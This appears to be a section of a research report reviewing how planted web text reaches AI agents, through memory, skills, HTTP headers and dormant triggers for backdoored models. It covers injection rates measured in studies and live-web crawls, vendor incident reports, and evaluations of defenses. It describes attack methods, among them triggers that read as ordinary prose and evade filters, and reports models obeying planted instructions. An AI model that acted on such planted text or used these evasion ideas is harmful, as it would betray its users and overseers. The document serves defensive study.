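*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of delayed effect in 474 scenarios, each with four versions, for a total of 1,896 test cases. In the first version, the agent reads the planted text and has to act on it during the same task. In the other three, the text remains in the conversation history, a memory store or a skill (a reusable set of written directions), and the agent then receives a harmless new request. The main benchmark used simulated tools, and fixed rules checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action.

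Some planted texts contained a dormant instruction. Others told the agent to get missing details from the user first, or supplied a false fact, such as the wrong product number for a later deletion. The table gives average success rates for seven models:

| Planted text | Same task | Conversation history | Memory | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
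| Instruction to get details from the user first | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| False fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

The paper's overall averages for the three rows are 26.8%, 24.2% and 45.6%. These understate the delayed effect because they include the same-task results.

A model that resists planted text at first may still act on it later. GPT-5.4 followed dormant instructions in 3.7% of same-task tests and in 35.2% of tests where the instructions came from memory.

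A failed attempt can also leave the planted text in an agent's memory. Agents saved something to memory in 84.1% of the dormant-instruction tests, far more often than they went on to cause harm. When agents had saved the text without acting on it, Li and colleagues tested them again in a new session. This raised the success rate among saved instructions from 41.0% to 85.6% for Qwen3.5-Plus, but only from 8.5% to 18.3% for the smaller Qwen3.5-Flash.

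How long the effect lasts depends on where the text is stored. In false-fact tests extended to as many as 20 interactions, success fell from 62.7% to 40.7% for text stored in conversation history, but only from 68.5% to 63.1% for text stored in skills. On four models, a monitor that checked tool results and blocked unsafe saves reduced average success from 31.8% to 16.4%.

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment in OpenCode, a real agent framework, with working file, database and web tools. The success rate was about 40% for both models tested, over 150 tasks each. They appended the planted text to a page the agent had retrieved, so the experiment measures whether agents keep the text and act on it, not whether a search would have found it.

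In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted false memories about the user in 15 kinds of documents, including news articles and code. The same template worked across many documents, as a broadcast would require. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8% of tests, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 false memories meant to influence its actions.

When a separate program managed the memories, the complete attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of conversation tests and in up to 66% of one group of agent tests. As in the OpenCode test, these rates apply only if the document has already reached the model.

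In both studies, the planted text creates an implant in a clean agent's stored state, and a later request triggers it. This is the seeding route from Matsuoka's analysis. It could partly solve the timing problem of a public page, because agents that read the page at different times over a month could all keep the same dormant rule until one event activates it in all of them together. Li and colleagues didn't test a shared event; each of their agents acted when its own simulated user made the relevant request.

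An agent could also save to memory the trigger for an implant in its weights. The trigger could then return to the agent's context in later sessions and activate the implant again, even after the page had been taken down. These studies don't test that either. An agent seems unlikely to save a set phrase that means nothing to the user, and a memory system that stores summaries might reword it. A cue based on a topic would be more likely to survive.

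Investigators could also compare the saved memories of affected agents to look for a shared passage, even if nobody had kept a copy of the original page.

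## Measurements of the live web and reported incidents

Several groups have searched the web for planted text and found thousands of pages with instructions for AI systems. Most of the instructions were crude and invisible to human readers. All of these searches looked for text that reads like an instruction, so they would miss a backdoor trigger written as ordinary prose. Nobody has measured how often agents retrieve a newly planted page on a popular subject.

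### A search of 1.2 billion URLs

Khodayari and colleagues compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as variations on a command to ignore earlier instructions. They searched for these phrases in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This half covers 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Using Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, they found another 3,346 matches in places that a crawler might not reach.

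The phrases matched 31,206 times in total. About half of the matches were in harmless content, such as tutorials, source code and news articles about prompt injection. The researchers removed these by grouping similar cases and checking them by hand, which left 15,387 confirmed instances on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts.

Only the Common Crawl results show how common these instructions are, because the researchers queried Censys and Shodan for the phrases directly. Common Crawl contained 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. An agent that read ten random pages per session would encounter such a page about once every 12,400 sessions. Real agents don't read random pages, however, and rates varied by site. The 10,000 most popular domains had lower rates than the rest, although job boards and shops had elevated rates even among popular sites.

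Website operators wrote 80.6% of the Common Crawl instances. Another 17.6% were in job postings, marketplace listings and similar material that people publish on someone else's platform, and 1.8% were in comments and other user posts. The gap between operators and user posts is much smaller when counted by host. The operators' 9,731 instances were on 179 hosts, and the 220 in user posts were on 81. One operator can add the same instruction to thousands of pages at once, while strangers plant text a few instances at a time on many sites.

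The researchers inferred the purpose of each instruction from its wording. Some had more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total:

| Apparent purpose | Instances | Hosts | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems | 8,894 | 1,864 | Demands for random numbers, nonsense or endless output |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 | Requests not to reuse the page or train on it |
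| Identifying AI bots | 3,096 | 245 | A word that an AI should include in its reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | A command to drop the current task |
| Improving a reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Demands for praise, citations or positive reviews |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 | Requests for the system prompt or other secrets |

An attempt to make agents recommend kettle B would belong in the fifth row, where 1,040 of the instances promote a product or other content. The bot identifiers include 598 honeypots, many of which tell an AI reader to contact an outside address. If an agent obeys, the site's operator learns that an AI has read the page, which the operator often can't tell from an ordinary server log. A hidden principal could use this to count AI readers, but the method depends on agents obeying a visible command.

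### Hidden, copied and long-lasting text

More than half of the instances (7,887) were in HTTP headers, the lines a server sends ahead of a page, which browsers don't display. Others were in code comments, page metadata or structured data meant for search engines. Another 4,608 were in ordinary page elements, but when the researchers loaded those pages in January 2026, they could see only 236 of them. In most of the remaining cases, the page's styling hid the text or the text was no longer there. At least 87% of all instances were invisible to human visitors.

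Hiding an instruction from people can also hide it from agents. A header reaches the model only if the fetch tool passes it on, so in many products the extraction factor $x$ would be close to zero for half of this collection. A hidden principal would do better to put a trigger in the visible text of an article, which most tools keep. Any visitor would find an explicit instruction there suspicious, but a trigger that reads like ordinary prose wouldn't need hiding.

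Most of the instances are copies of one another. Khodayari and colleagues sorted them by wording into 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95% of the instances. The most common template, a demand for random numbers, appears 3,504 times. Another, which asks the model to repeat a fixed piece of text forever, is on 1,018 hosts, half of those in the dataset, and almost always on a single page of each. The researchers found no evidence of coordination, but a widely copied snippet or shared server software would produce this pattern. Probably far fewer than 2,042 people, therefore, independently decided to plant text.

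The text often stays online for months. Archived copies of the same pages already contained the instruction in 93% of cases three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier. These figures overstate how long planted text normally lasts, because they start from pages where it survived until October 2025. By January 2026, about a third of the instructions in ordinary page elements had disappeared, some because a job listing had closed. Even so, most of this text would have stayed online for the month the kettle page needed to reach its readers.

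### How often clean models obey

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of these instructions, each worded differently, by asking 13 clean models to summarize the pages containing them. Each model received every page in the four forms described earlier, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

Compliance was 3.9% for plain text, 1.1% for both HTML and browser snapshots, and 0.2% for the server's raw response. Three small open models reached 8% on plain text, while the other groups of models ranged from 2.4% to 3.4%. Models can probably dismiss the text more easily when the markup contains clues that it was hidden.

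Some trials counted as resistance were actually errors, because the HTML and raw-response forms were too long for some models' contexts. About 20% of the HTML trials and 26% of the raw-response trials ended in an error. Excluding those trials raises compliance only to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses, so errors explain little of the gap with plain text. The corrected rates may still be somewhat low, since small models were both the most compliant and the most sensitive to long pages.

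The closed models pointed out the injection in 25% of trials, and the small models in 5%. In six trials, a model identified the malicious instruction and then obeyed it. A warning in the output therefore doesn't prove that the instruction had no effect.

Summarizing a page is a mild test because the models had no tools and couldn't buy or delete anything. Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* describes a June 2026 test of twelve consumer assistants. Each received its own copy of a page about earbuds, at an address nobody else knew, and an innocent question about whether to buy them. One assistant obeyed the instruction hidden in the page, and three warned the user. With a sample of twelve, the true share that would obey could be anything from under 1% to more than a third.

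Whether an agent follows planted instructions also depends on what the user asks for. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) tested three Claude models in Claude Code. The models found the planted headers but didn't act on them by default. When the user asked them to do as the site directed, they complied in seven of nine runs. A developer who asks an agent to follow a tool's online documentation gives the site this kind of authority.

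### Malicious pages

Andrews works for Signals Corps, which sells security software for AI agents. Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, which have published the most detailed malicious cases, also sell protection against these attacks. All three companies benefit if customers take the threat seriously, and they choose which cases to publish.

Andrews nevertheless found little malice. In 217 million responses from Common Crawl's September 2026 edition, 7,959 sites sent a header aimed at AI systems, but only 30 attempted an injection, and 22 of those were pranks. Nearly all the rest pointed agents to another resource, usually a file of guidance for AI readers. Signals Corps also read such files on 113,457 sites and found injection attempts in two. Writing for agents has become routine, so a page that addresses them is no longer suspicious in itself.

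Google reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 from a search of Common Crawl. It matched popular injection phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the results and had people check them. Most of what it found was pranks, advice on how to summarize a page, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away. The few attempts to steal data or delete files were unsophisticated. Google measured a 32% rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026 but gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could be a few pages or many.

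Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, described twelve live cases from its own and its customers' monitoring data. One page contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 to an attacker's account, and another contained instructions to delete databases. A scam advertisement for military glasses contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed ad checker, and it ranks severity by the attacker's goal rather than the outcome.

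Visible text was the most common way of delivering an instruction in Unit 42's data, at 37.8%, whereas Khodayari and colleagues found that nearly all instructions in their data were hidden. The two teams collected their data differently, and neither collection is a random sample of what agents read.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* covers two campaigns that also tried to get their pages found. In the first, the attackers published documentation for a fake programming library and filled the page with search keywords. Hidden text told agents to buy a three-dollar license to fix an error. Because the library was fake, few genuine pages competed with this one in searches for the library's name. The subjects that are easiest to dominate in search have hardly any audience, but the attackers had one way around this problem. They ran ten GitHub repositories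 that linked to pages of this kind, which could bring in readers who would never have searched for the library.

Zscaler tested 26 models in an agent that could make payments with no spending limit, and four paid. The second campaign imitated a cryptocurrency service and told agents that the fake site was the official one. No model treated the fake site as official when it could also see the real site. Without the real site, two models did, each under different conditions.

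The reports by Unit 42 and Zscaler overlap. One of Unit 42's twelve cases, a fake running-shoe shop, also appears in Zscaler's list of sites connected to the first campaign. Adding up vendors' cases would therefore count some attackers twice.

### What a search for instructions misses

Khodayari and colleagues describe their total as a lower bound on explicit, text-based injections, and Google says its method may miss uncommon wording. For hidden signals, these measurements miss much more than those caveats suggest.

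The low counts provide information about crude injections but almost none about hidden signals. Suppose the kettle review contains a phrase that activates a backdoored model but means nothing to anyone else. The phrase probably matches none of the 3,963 search terms. If it matched one by coincidence, a human checker would see no instruction to an AI and reject it as a false positive. Khodayari and colleagues would have reported the same 15,387 instances whether a hidden principal had planted the phrase on no pages or on 100,000. They could have found a password placed beside a familiar kind of command, but not a bare trigger or a news-like cue for a loyal model.

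A trigger can also be an ordinary-looking word, which wouldn't stand out in a search of the web. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that innocuous words on politically sensitive subjects led DeepSeek-R1 to write less secure code. The words were in the prompt, not on a web page, and the result could be an unplanned side effect of training.

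A site can also show agents a different page from the one it shows Common Crawl. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the server had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. Servers that can classify visitors this way could also show planted text only to particular agents.

A more direct method would be to run a suspect model on the pages and watch for changes in behavior. For 1.2 billion pages, the model would have to process about 3 trillion tokens, based on the average page length that Anthropic gives. This test could still miss a trigger that also depends on the user's task or the harness.

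### A published trigger that stopped agents

Anthropic publishes a test string that makes Claude stop responding, so that developers can check how their software handles a refusal. The string works much like a backdoor trigger, and anyone can put it on a page that Claude reads, but it isn't an implant because Anthropic documents it openly.

*The Refusal String Attack* (2026) reports that someone posted the refusal string on a Wikipedia talk page that a scheduled agent fetched regularly, and the agent's session ended every time. Posting the string required only a Wikipedia account. Frichette warned that it would also work from documents in a RAG store, such as support tickets and wiki pages. That warning is now filed as deprecated, so the string may no longer have this effect. Andrews found two sites that sent anti-AI protest headers containing strings named after Anthropic's test triggers.

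The talk page affected only one known agent, but the same text could have stopped any Claude agent that read it while the string still worked. There is no reason to think it would have affected other companies' models. The incident also supports Matsuoka's warning that a trigger works for anyone who learns it, since Anthropic created the string for testing and strangers used it to interrupt other people's agents. Researchers can recognize this string on the web because Anthropic published it, but they could not recognize a secret string this way.

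### One person's posts and a network of websites

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a new model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's posts on X before answering questions about disputed subjects, such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this and found no instruction for it in the system prompt. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and looked for the views of the company or Musk so that it could match them. xAI changed the system prompt to stop this.

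Until then, one person's public posts could influence answers in many other people's sessions. This resembles the third kettle case, since the model read ordinary text and inferred on its own what would suit someone. But users could see the searches, and there is no public evidence that anyone built this behavior in deliberately.

Grok also searched for the posts itself. If an implant did the same, its principal would not have to arrange for a page to be retrieved, and a new post could take effect within minutes. However, every activation would begin with a search for the same person, which would stand out in the provider's logs.

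The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material, tries to influence chatbots through sheer volume. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reported in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* that four chatbots repeated false claims in only 5% of answers and referred to the network's sites in 8%.

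The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard asked about specific false claims the network had spread, and some of its prompts assumed the claim was true. Alyukov and colleagues asked a wider mix of questions, and the network's sites came up mainly when a question closely followed one of its claims and few reputable sources had covered the subject. This fits the retrieval experiments, in which planted text did best where it had little competition.

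Both figures could understate how useful such a network would be for sending a signal. They are based on answers that repeat a claim or refer to a site, but a trigger only has to enter the model's context. A chatbot might correctly dismiss an article's claims after reading the trigger in it.

### Text that ends up in a model or its memory

*Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) gives the first-hand account of the DeepSeek R1 case that Banerjee and Aarne call a successful backdoor. Pliny had published a collection of jailbreaks, texts that get models to drop their safety restrictions, for more than 25 models. In January 2025, R1 dropped its restrictions when a user's prompt referred to this work, even though it had no internet access. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that DeepSeek must have trained on the collection. About six months earlier, participants in an online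 discussion had predicted that planted text would take roughly six months to appear in new models, because companies update their training data only periodically.

The case is a plausible example of public text changing a later model, but the evidence for a backdoor is thin. Figueroa and Pliny inferred what was in the training data from how the model behaved, and they had no version of R1 trained without the collection for comparison. The prompt also openly asked the model to free itself from its restrictions, so it may have worked as an ordinary jailbreak. R1 could also have learned about Pliny from other pages.

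Companies have also tried to plant text in assistants' memories. In February 2026, Microsoft reported finding 50 different prompts written for this purpose by 31 companies, in links seen in email traffic over 60 days. Many of the links were behind buttons offering to summarize a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were real businesses, including a security vendor. Free software tools made such buttons easy to add.

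These links avoid the main difficulty of indirect prompt injection because the text arrives as the user's own message, so the assistant has no reason to treat it as untrusted data. In effect, the many people who click the button each paste the same direct prompt into their own session. Each click reaches only one person's assistant, but the saved preference can influence later conversations on other subjects.

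This is a commercial version of the seeding route, in which ordinary product questions later act as the trigger. The 50 prompts show that companies want this kind of influence, but Microsoft didn't measure how often the assistants saved the instruction or changed their recommendations. It says the effect varied between products and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviors reported earlier.

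### Agents that check a shared page on a schedule

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, came closer to a working broadcast channel. People joined by having their agent read a file of directions from the site. These directions had the agent return every few hours to fetch and follow a page of instructions. Willison pointed out that whoever controlled the site, including someone who had broken into it, could change the instructions for all of these agents.

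Visits to an ordinary public page can be spread over weeks. The kettle page, for example, took 30 days to reach its 200,000 sessions. A new instruction can reach agents much faster if they share a routine of checking the same page. If every agent checks it once every four hours, at times spread evenly over that period, half of them will have read the instruction after two hours and all of them after four.

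The security company Wiz then found that the site's database was open to outsiders. About 1.5 million registered agents belonged to only 17,000 people, so the number of accounts was a poor guide to how many agents were active. Outsiders could also edit existing posts until the site fixed the flaw. There is no public evidence that anyone used either the routine or the flaw to command the agents as a group.

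None of this required an implant, because the owners had told their agents to follow the page. With an implant, the principal could hide the signal in an ordinary post and keep the instructions harmless to every other reader. Moltbook shows that many people will connect their agents to a source that a stranger controls. A principal needs these connections to broadcast a signal and can't otherwise arrange them.

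### The precedent in ordinary malware

Conventional malware has used public posts in this way for years. MITRE, a nonprofit that maintains a widely used catalog of attack techniques, calls this a dead drop resolver. The malware reads a post on a legitimate website and extracts the address of the server that sends it commands. The traffic looks like normal browsing, and the attacker can move to a new server by changing the post.

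In 2017, the security company ESET described a malicious browser extension from Turla, an espionage group that researchers link to Russia. The extension read the comments under a photo on Britney Spears's Instagram account. It calculated a number from each comment, and when the number matched a stored value, it extracted a web address from that comment. To anyone else, the comment looked like one from a fan. The link had received only 17 visits in the month the comment appeared, which led ESET to suspect a trial run.

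As with a backdoored model, the hidden program was already in place, and the public text only had to supply the signal. A search for suspicious instructions would have missed this comment too. ESET found it by analyzing the extension's code, which showed which page the extension read and how it recognized the right comment. Nobody can yet recover a trigger from a model's weights as reliably, so a trigger implanted in a model might stay hidden for longer.

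In other respects, the malware was easier to signal than AI agents are. Its developers programmed it to visit one particular page, whereas most agents read whatever their users' tasks lead them to, so the principal has to get the planted text in front of them. Moltbook's routine is an exception. The extension also applied an exact test to each comment and would give the same result every time. A model's response to a trigger is learned, and the experiments with coding agents showed how much it can vary with the task and the harness. Malware can also check a digital signature so that only its developers can send it orders, but a language model can't reliably do this by reading text.

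## Tests of prompt-injection defenses against planted triggers

Since a language model can't verify who wrote a text, companies filter what their agents read, label it as untrusted, train models to resist instructions in it and restrict what agents can do after reading it. They designed these defenses to protect clean models, which have no backdoor, from prompt injection.

A hidden principal would plant a trigger, either alone or beside an instruction. Researchers have tested some defenses against a trigger planted with an instruction. For a trigger alone, the answers below are inferences from how each defense works.

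### Ordinary injection against current agents

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a large public competition in which people tried to hijack agents with planted text. The security company Gray Swan ran it with several AI companies and with government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. Attacks from later rounds now serve as a benchmark for new models.

The table combines results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) with one result from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). A system card is a company's safety report on a model. The Claude figures are for the model with extended reasoning switched on.

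| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Attack success without extra safeguards | Attack success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan attacks | 1 | 0.2% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan attacks | 15 | 2.0% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 200 per scenario | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5, operating a computer's graphical interface | 200 per scenario | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
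| Claude Opus 5, browsing | 10 per scenario | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | None in 129 scenarios |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan attacks (tested by Anthropic) | 1 | 3.1%, possibly with some safeguards | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan attacks (tested by Anthropic) | 15 | 20.0%, possibly with some safeguards | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra, larger set of Gray Swan attacks | 15 | Not given | 8.5% |

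Attackers succeed much more often when they can make repeated attempts. If every attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 38% of the time. The measured rate was 20%, which suggests that successes cluster in the more vulnerable scenarios. They clearly did in Opus 5's browsing results, where about 48 of 1,290 attempts succeeded, all in 11 scenarios. Attacks in those scenarios worked more than 40% of the time.

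This clustering makes the average a poor predictor of how well a broadcast would work, because a planter could test several texts privately and publish only the one that works. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the target deployment and risk detection with each attempt. Both points apply less when anyone can buy the target product and test it on their own account.

The browsing result with safeguards is the best in the table, with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, but up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable.

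The results for Opus 5 and Astra aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI used 1,810 attacks and Anthropic used 1,130. The attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts was 20.0% on Anthropic's set and 27.0% on OpenAI's.

OpenAI also reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in an internal test. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and OpenAI used the same approach to train Astra, so an unfamiliar attacker might succeed more often. In an earlier OpenAI test against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Benchmarks built from human attacks may therefore understate what an automated attacker could achieve.

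Models have quickly become better at resisting prompt injection. VentureBeat reports that, in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a single injection attempt against an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. A series of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. By July, 200 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded in only one of 14 scenarios.

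A model can resist prompt injection well in one setting and poorly in another. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of coding attempts and 29.7% of browsing attempts without safeguards. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks from the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

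*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve frontier models and scored whether the agent stayed safe separately from whether it recognized the attack. Agents that stayed safe often did not recognize it. If an agent ignores planted text without reporting it, the page stays up and other agents can still encounter it.

A backdoor becomes relatively more useful as clean models get better at resisting injected instructions. In the earlier comparison, a trigger moved more agents than a plain instruction if over 0.53% of the agents reading the page ran the backdoored model. If clean models obey only 0.2% of instructions, that threshold falls to about 0.21%.

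### Filters that look for instructions

A filter reads incoming text before the agent acts on it and flags anything that looks like an injected instruction. Anthropic uses such filters, which it calls prompt injection probes, in many of its products. In the coding test, they reduced successful attempts on Opus 5 by about two-thirds.

A filter can still catch a trigger planted beside an instruction by recognizing the instruction, but a backdoored model is much more likely to obey any instruction the filter misses. If a filter misses one instruction in ten and a clean model obeys 0.5% of those, the attack succeeds 0.05% of the time. If a backdoored model obeys 98% of them, the attack succeeds 9.8% of the time, nearly 200 times as often.

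A trigger alone contains no instruction, so it would get past this kind of filter and escape the searches of the live web. The filter could block the trigger only if the defender already knew it.

The filter should also run on a model that doesn't share the implant. Otherwise the trigger could make the filter approve the text, much as Davidson's password could switch off the monitors.

### Labels and training that rely on the model

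Other defenses leave the text in the context and try to make the model treat it as data. Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting to isolate untrusted text, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. *IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) lists three versions, which put boundaries around the text, insert a marker throughout it or encode it. Developers can also remind the model that the user's request takes priority.

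A method called StruQ teaches a model, through training, to answer the user and ignore instructions that appear in data. Its training prompts have separate sections for instructions and data, with a stray instruction placed in the data section.

SecAlign extends this by also showing the model the answer it should avoid. For each training example, it minimizes the following loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

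Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer to the user and $y_l$ is the answer to the stray instruction. $\pi$ gives the probability of an answer under the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives it under the same model before this training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$, often 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in these probabilities. The two models are identical at the start, so the loss is 0.693. With $\beta = 0.1$, if training doubles the probability of $y_w$ and halves that of $y_l$, the loss falls to 0.626.

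As with the reinforcement learning in the agent experiments, nothing in this training directly penalizes the hidden behavior if the trigger never appears.

In *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested prompt-injection defenses, including SecAlign and StruQ, on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The planted instruction told the model to output a phishing address. With SecAlign, five kinds of ordinary attack succeeded at most 0.4% of the time, but backdoored models complied 97.8% to 98.2% of the time when the text also contained the backdoor's trigger. With StruQ, ordinary attacks succeeded up to 39.4% of the time, and backdoored models complied at least 96.4% of the time when the trigger was present.

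All the test prompts kept instructions and data in separate sections, so simple labeling didn't stop the backdoor either. Chen and colleagues didn't test the stronger versions of spotlighting, which insert a marker throughout the text or encode it. These might change a fixed trigger phrase enough that the backdoor no longer recognizes it, but a trigger based on a topic would probably still work.

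Three kinds of reminder did no better, and the backdoored models still complied in every phishing test. One kind also raised the success rate of the simplest ordinary attack on Llama 3 from 25.8% to 71.0%.

SecAlign had some effect in other tasks. One of the three backdoored models complied only 50% of the time when the planted instruction asked for an advertisement, perhaps because SecAlign's training examples resembled that request. When the developer's prompt told the models to protect a password, the trigger made them reveal it about 60% of the time. A direct prohibition from the developer may therefore give some protection, but far too little to rely on.

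In a separate test without defenses, the backdoored models also almost never answered the user's original question. A shopper who asked for a kettle comparison and got something unrelated would notice. A hidden principal would need a subtler backdoor, and these experiments don't show whether it would resist the same training equally well.

The results also come from models that only wrote text and were much smaller than those behind popular assistants. But someone who publishes a backdoored open-weight model could install the backdoor after the developer's defensive training, when that training could no longer remove it.

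Chen and colleagues always placed the trigger beside an instruction. Training of this kind teaches a model to choose between competing instructions, so it seems even less relevant to a trigger on its own. If the kettle review contains no instruction, the user's instruction is the only one in the context, and the model can appear to follow it while recommending kettle B.

### Separating the reader from the part that acts

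A developer can also keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses actions. In one common design, a planning model receives the user's request but none of the retrieved text, which a separate model without tools reads. CaMeL adds software that carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks whether the agent may use it in a given action. According to the *IPI-proxy* paper, CaMeL provides provable guarantees on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with planted attacks. Microsoft's FIDES also enforces rules on how information may flow through an agent.

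For the kettle request, the planner's steps might be to fetch three reviews, extract each kettle's noise level and pick the quietest. The reader then fills in the three numbers. A review might contain an instruction to email the user's address book to a stranger, but the reader can't send email and the planner never receives the instruction.

This should also work if both parts run the same backdoored model. The trigger may activate the reader's backdoor, but the reader has no tools, and the trigger never reaches the planner. This holds whether or not the text contains an instruction. Defenses that rely on recognizing or ignoring instructions don't offer this protection against a bare trigger.

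The reader can still corrupt the information it returns. It might report that kettle A produces 80 decibels instead of 60, and the planner would then choose kettle B while following a valid plan. The trigger might also reach the planner if the planner reads free text from the reader. Limiting the reader's output to numbers or a short list of choices mostly prevents this.

The design also doesn't protect against a trigger in the user's request, the system prompt or the date, because all of these reach the planner. It suits some tasks poorly, such as when a coding agent has to learn an unfamiliar tool from its documentation and can't finish its plan before reading it.

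### Limits enforced outside the model

Matsuoka favors limits enforced by ordinary software because they can block an action whatever the model intended. If an agent's credentials allow it to read a database but not delete anything, the database will reject a deletion request whether it comes from a clean model that obeyed a planted instruction, a backdoored model, a secretly loyal model or a model that made an honest mistake.

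For the backdoored coding agents in *Kerkoporta*, blocking the environment's access to outside addresses should prevent the leaked commands and the remote access, and a protected backup would let users restore the deleted project.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* argues that a control at one layer of an agent can't detect an attack at another. This is true of filters, which can't see an implant in the model's weights, but a permission check can contain an attack without detecting it. The survey also found no published defense specifically against trigger-based attacks at the layer where agents use tools. Only 18 of its 116 papers were about defenses, so this gap reflects how little research had been published by April 2026 more than what companies use.

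Limits on an agent's connections have to cover every route by which data can leave. In the EchoLeak attack, a single email made Microsoft 365 Copilot send out company data through images and links that it normally handled. A list of approved websites also leaves a gap, because an attacker may be able to post a comment on an approved site, but it still reduces the number of pages where a trigger can reach the agent.

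Fixed permissions can't block bad uses of a tool without also blocking good ones. In *SIEVE*, Liang, Hu and colleagues give the example of an agent that pays a bill using a document that contains both the real account and a demand for a false service fee. Both payments use the same authorized tool and take their details from the same document.

SIEVE therefore compares each proposed action with the user's request. Before the agent reads anything, it lists the tool calls the request should need and where each detail should come from. Ordinary code approves actions that match. A language model helps assess the rest, with a score made up of four parts:

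$$S = 0.1\,S_{\text{relevance}} + 0.7\,S_{\text{necessity}} + 0.1\,S_{\text{source}} + 0.1\,(1 - S_{\text{risk}})$$

Each part lies between 0 and 1. The software approves the action if $S$ is at least 0.8, blocks it if $S$ is 0.5 or less, and otherwise asks the user.

Suppose a user asks only for a comparison and the agent tries to buy kettle B. With invented scores of 0.9 for relevance, 0.2 for necessity, 0.5 for source and 0.8 for risk, the total is 0.30, and the software blocks the purchase. If the user had instead asked the agent to buy the quietest kettle, a purchase would be necessary. Raising the necessity score to 0.9 brings the total to 0.79, so the software asks the user to approve the purchase, and the user may see no reason to object to kettle B.

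SIEVE held the attack success rate to 0.34% on AgentDojo, where most attacks are open attempts to override the user. The rate was 5.94% on AgentLure, where attacks are disguised as evidence relevant to the task. Liang and colleagues used different underlying models for the two tests, which may explain part of the difference.

These tests used clean models. The code that checks for matches would treat a backdoored agent the same way as a clean one. But the defense's language model sees the agent's history, including the pages the agent has read, so a trigger could also activate that model if it has the same implant as the agent. A model from another company would be safer.

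Anthropic's strongest safeguards, called auto mode, combine the filter on incoming text with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. An ordinary attack has to get past both, but a bare trigger would probably pass the filter, leaving only the classifier to stop it. The finding that no attack succeeded in 129 browsing scenarios therefore doesn't apply to bare triggers.

### Human confirmation

Asking the user before making a purchase or sending a message works only if the model can't skip the question. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to stop and ask. In difficult workplace tasks, adding the policy reduced harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. These tasks used ambiguous instructions and complex permissions to cause mistakes, so they don't measure resistance to planted triggers.

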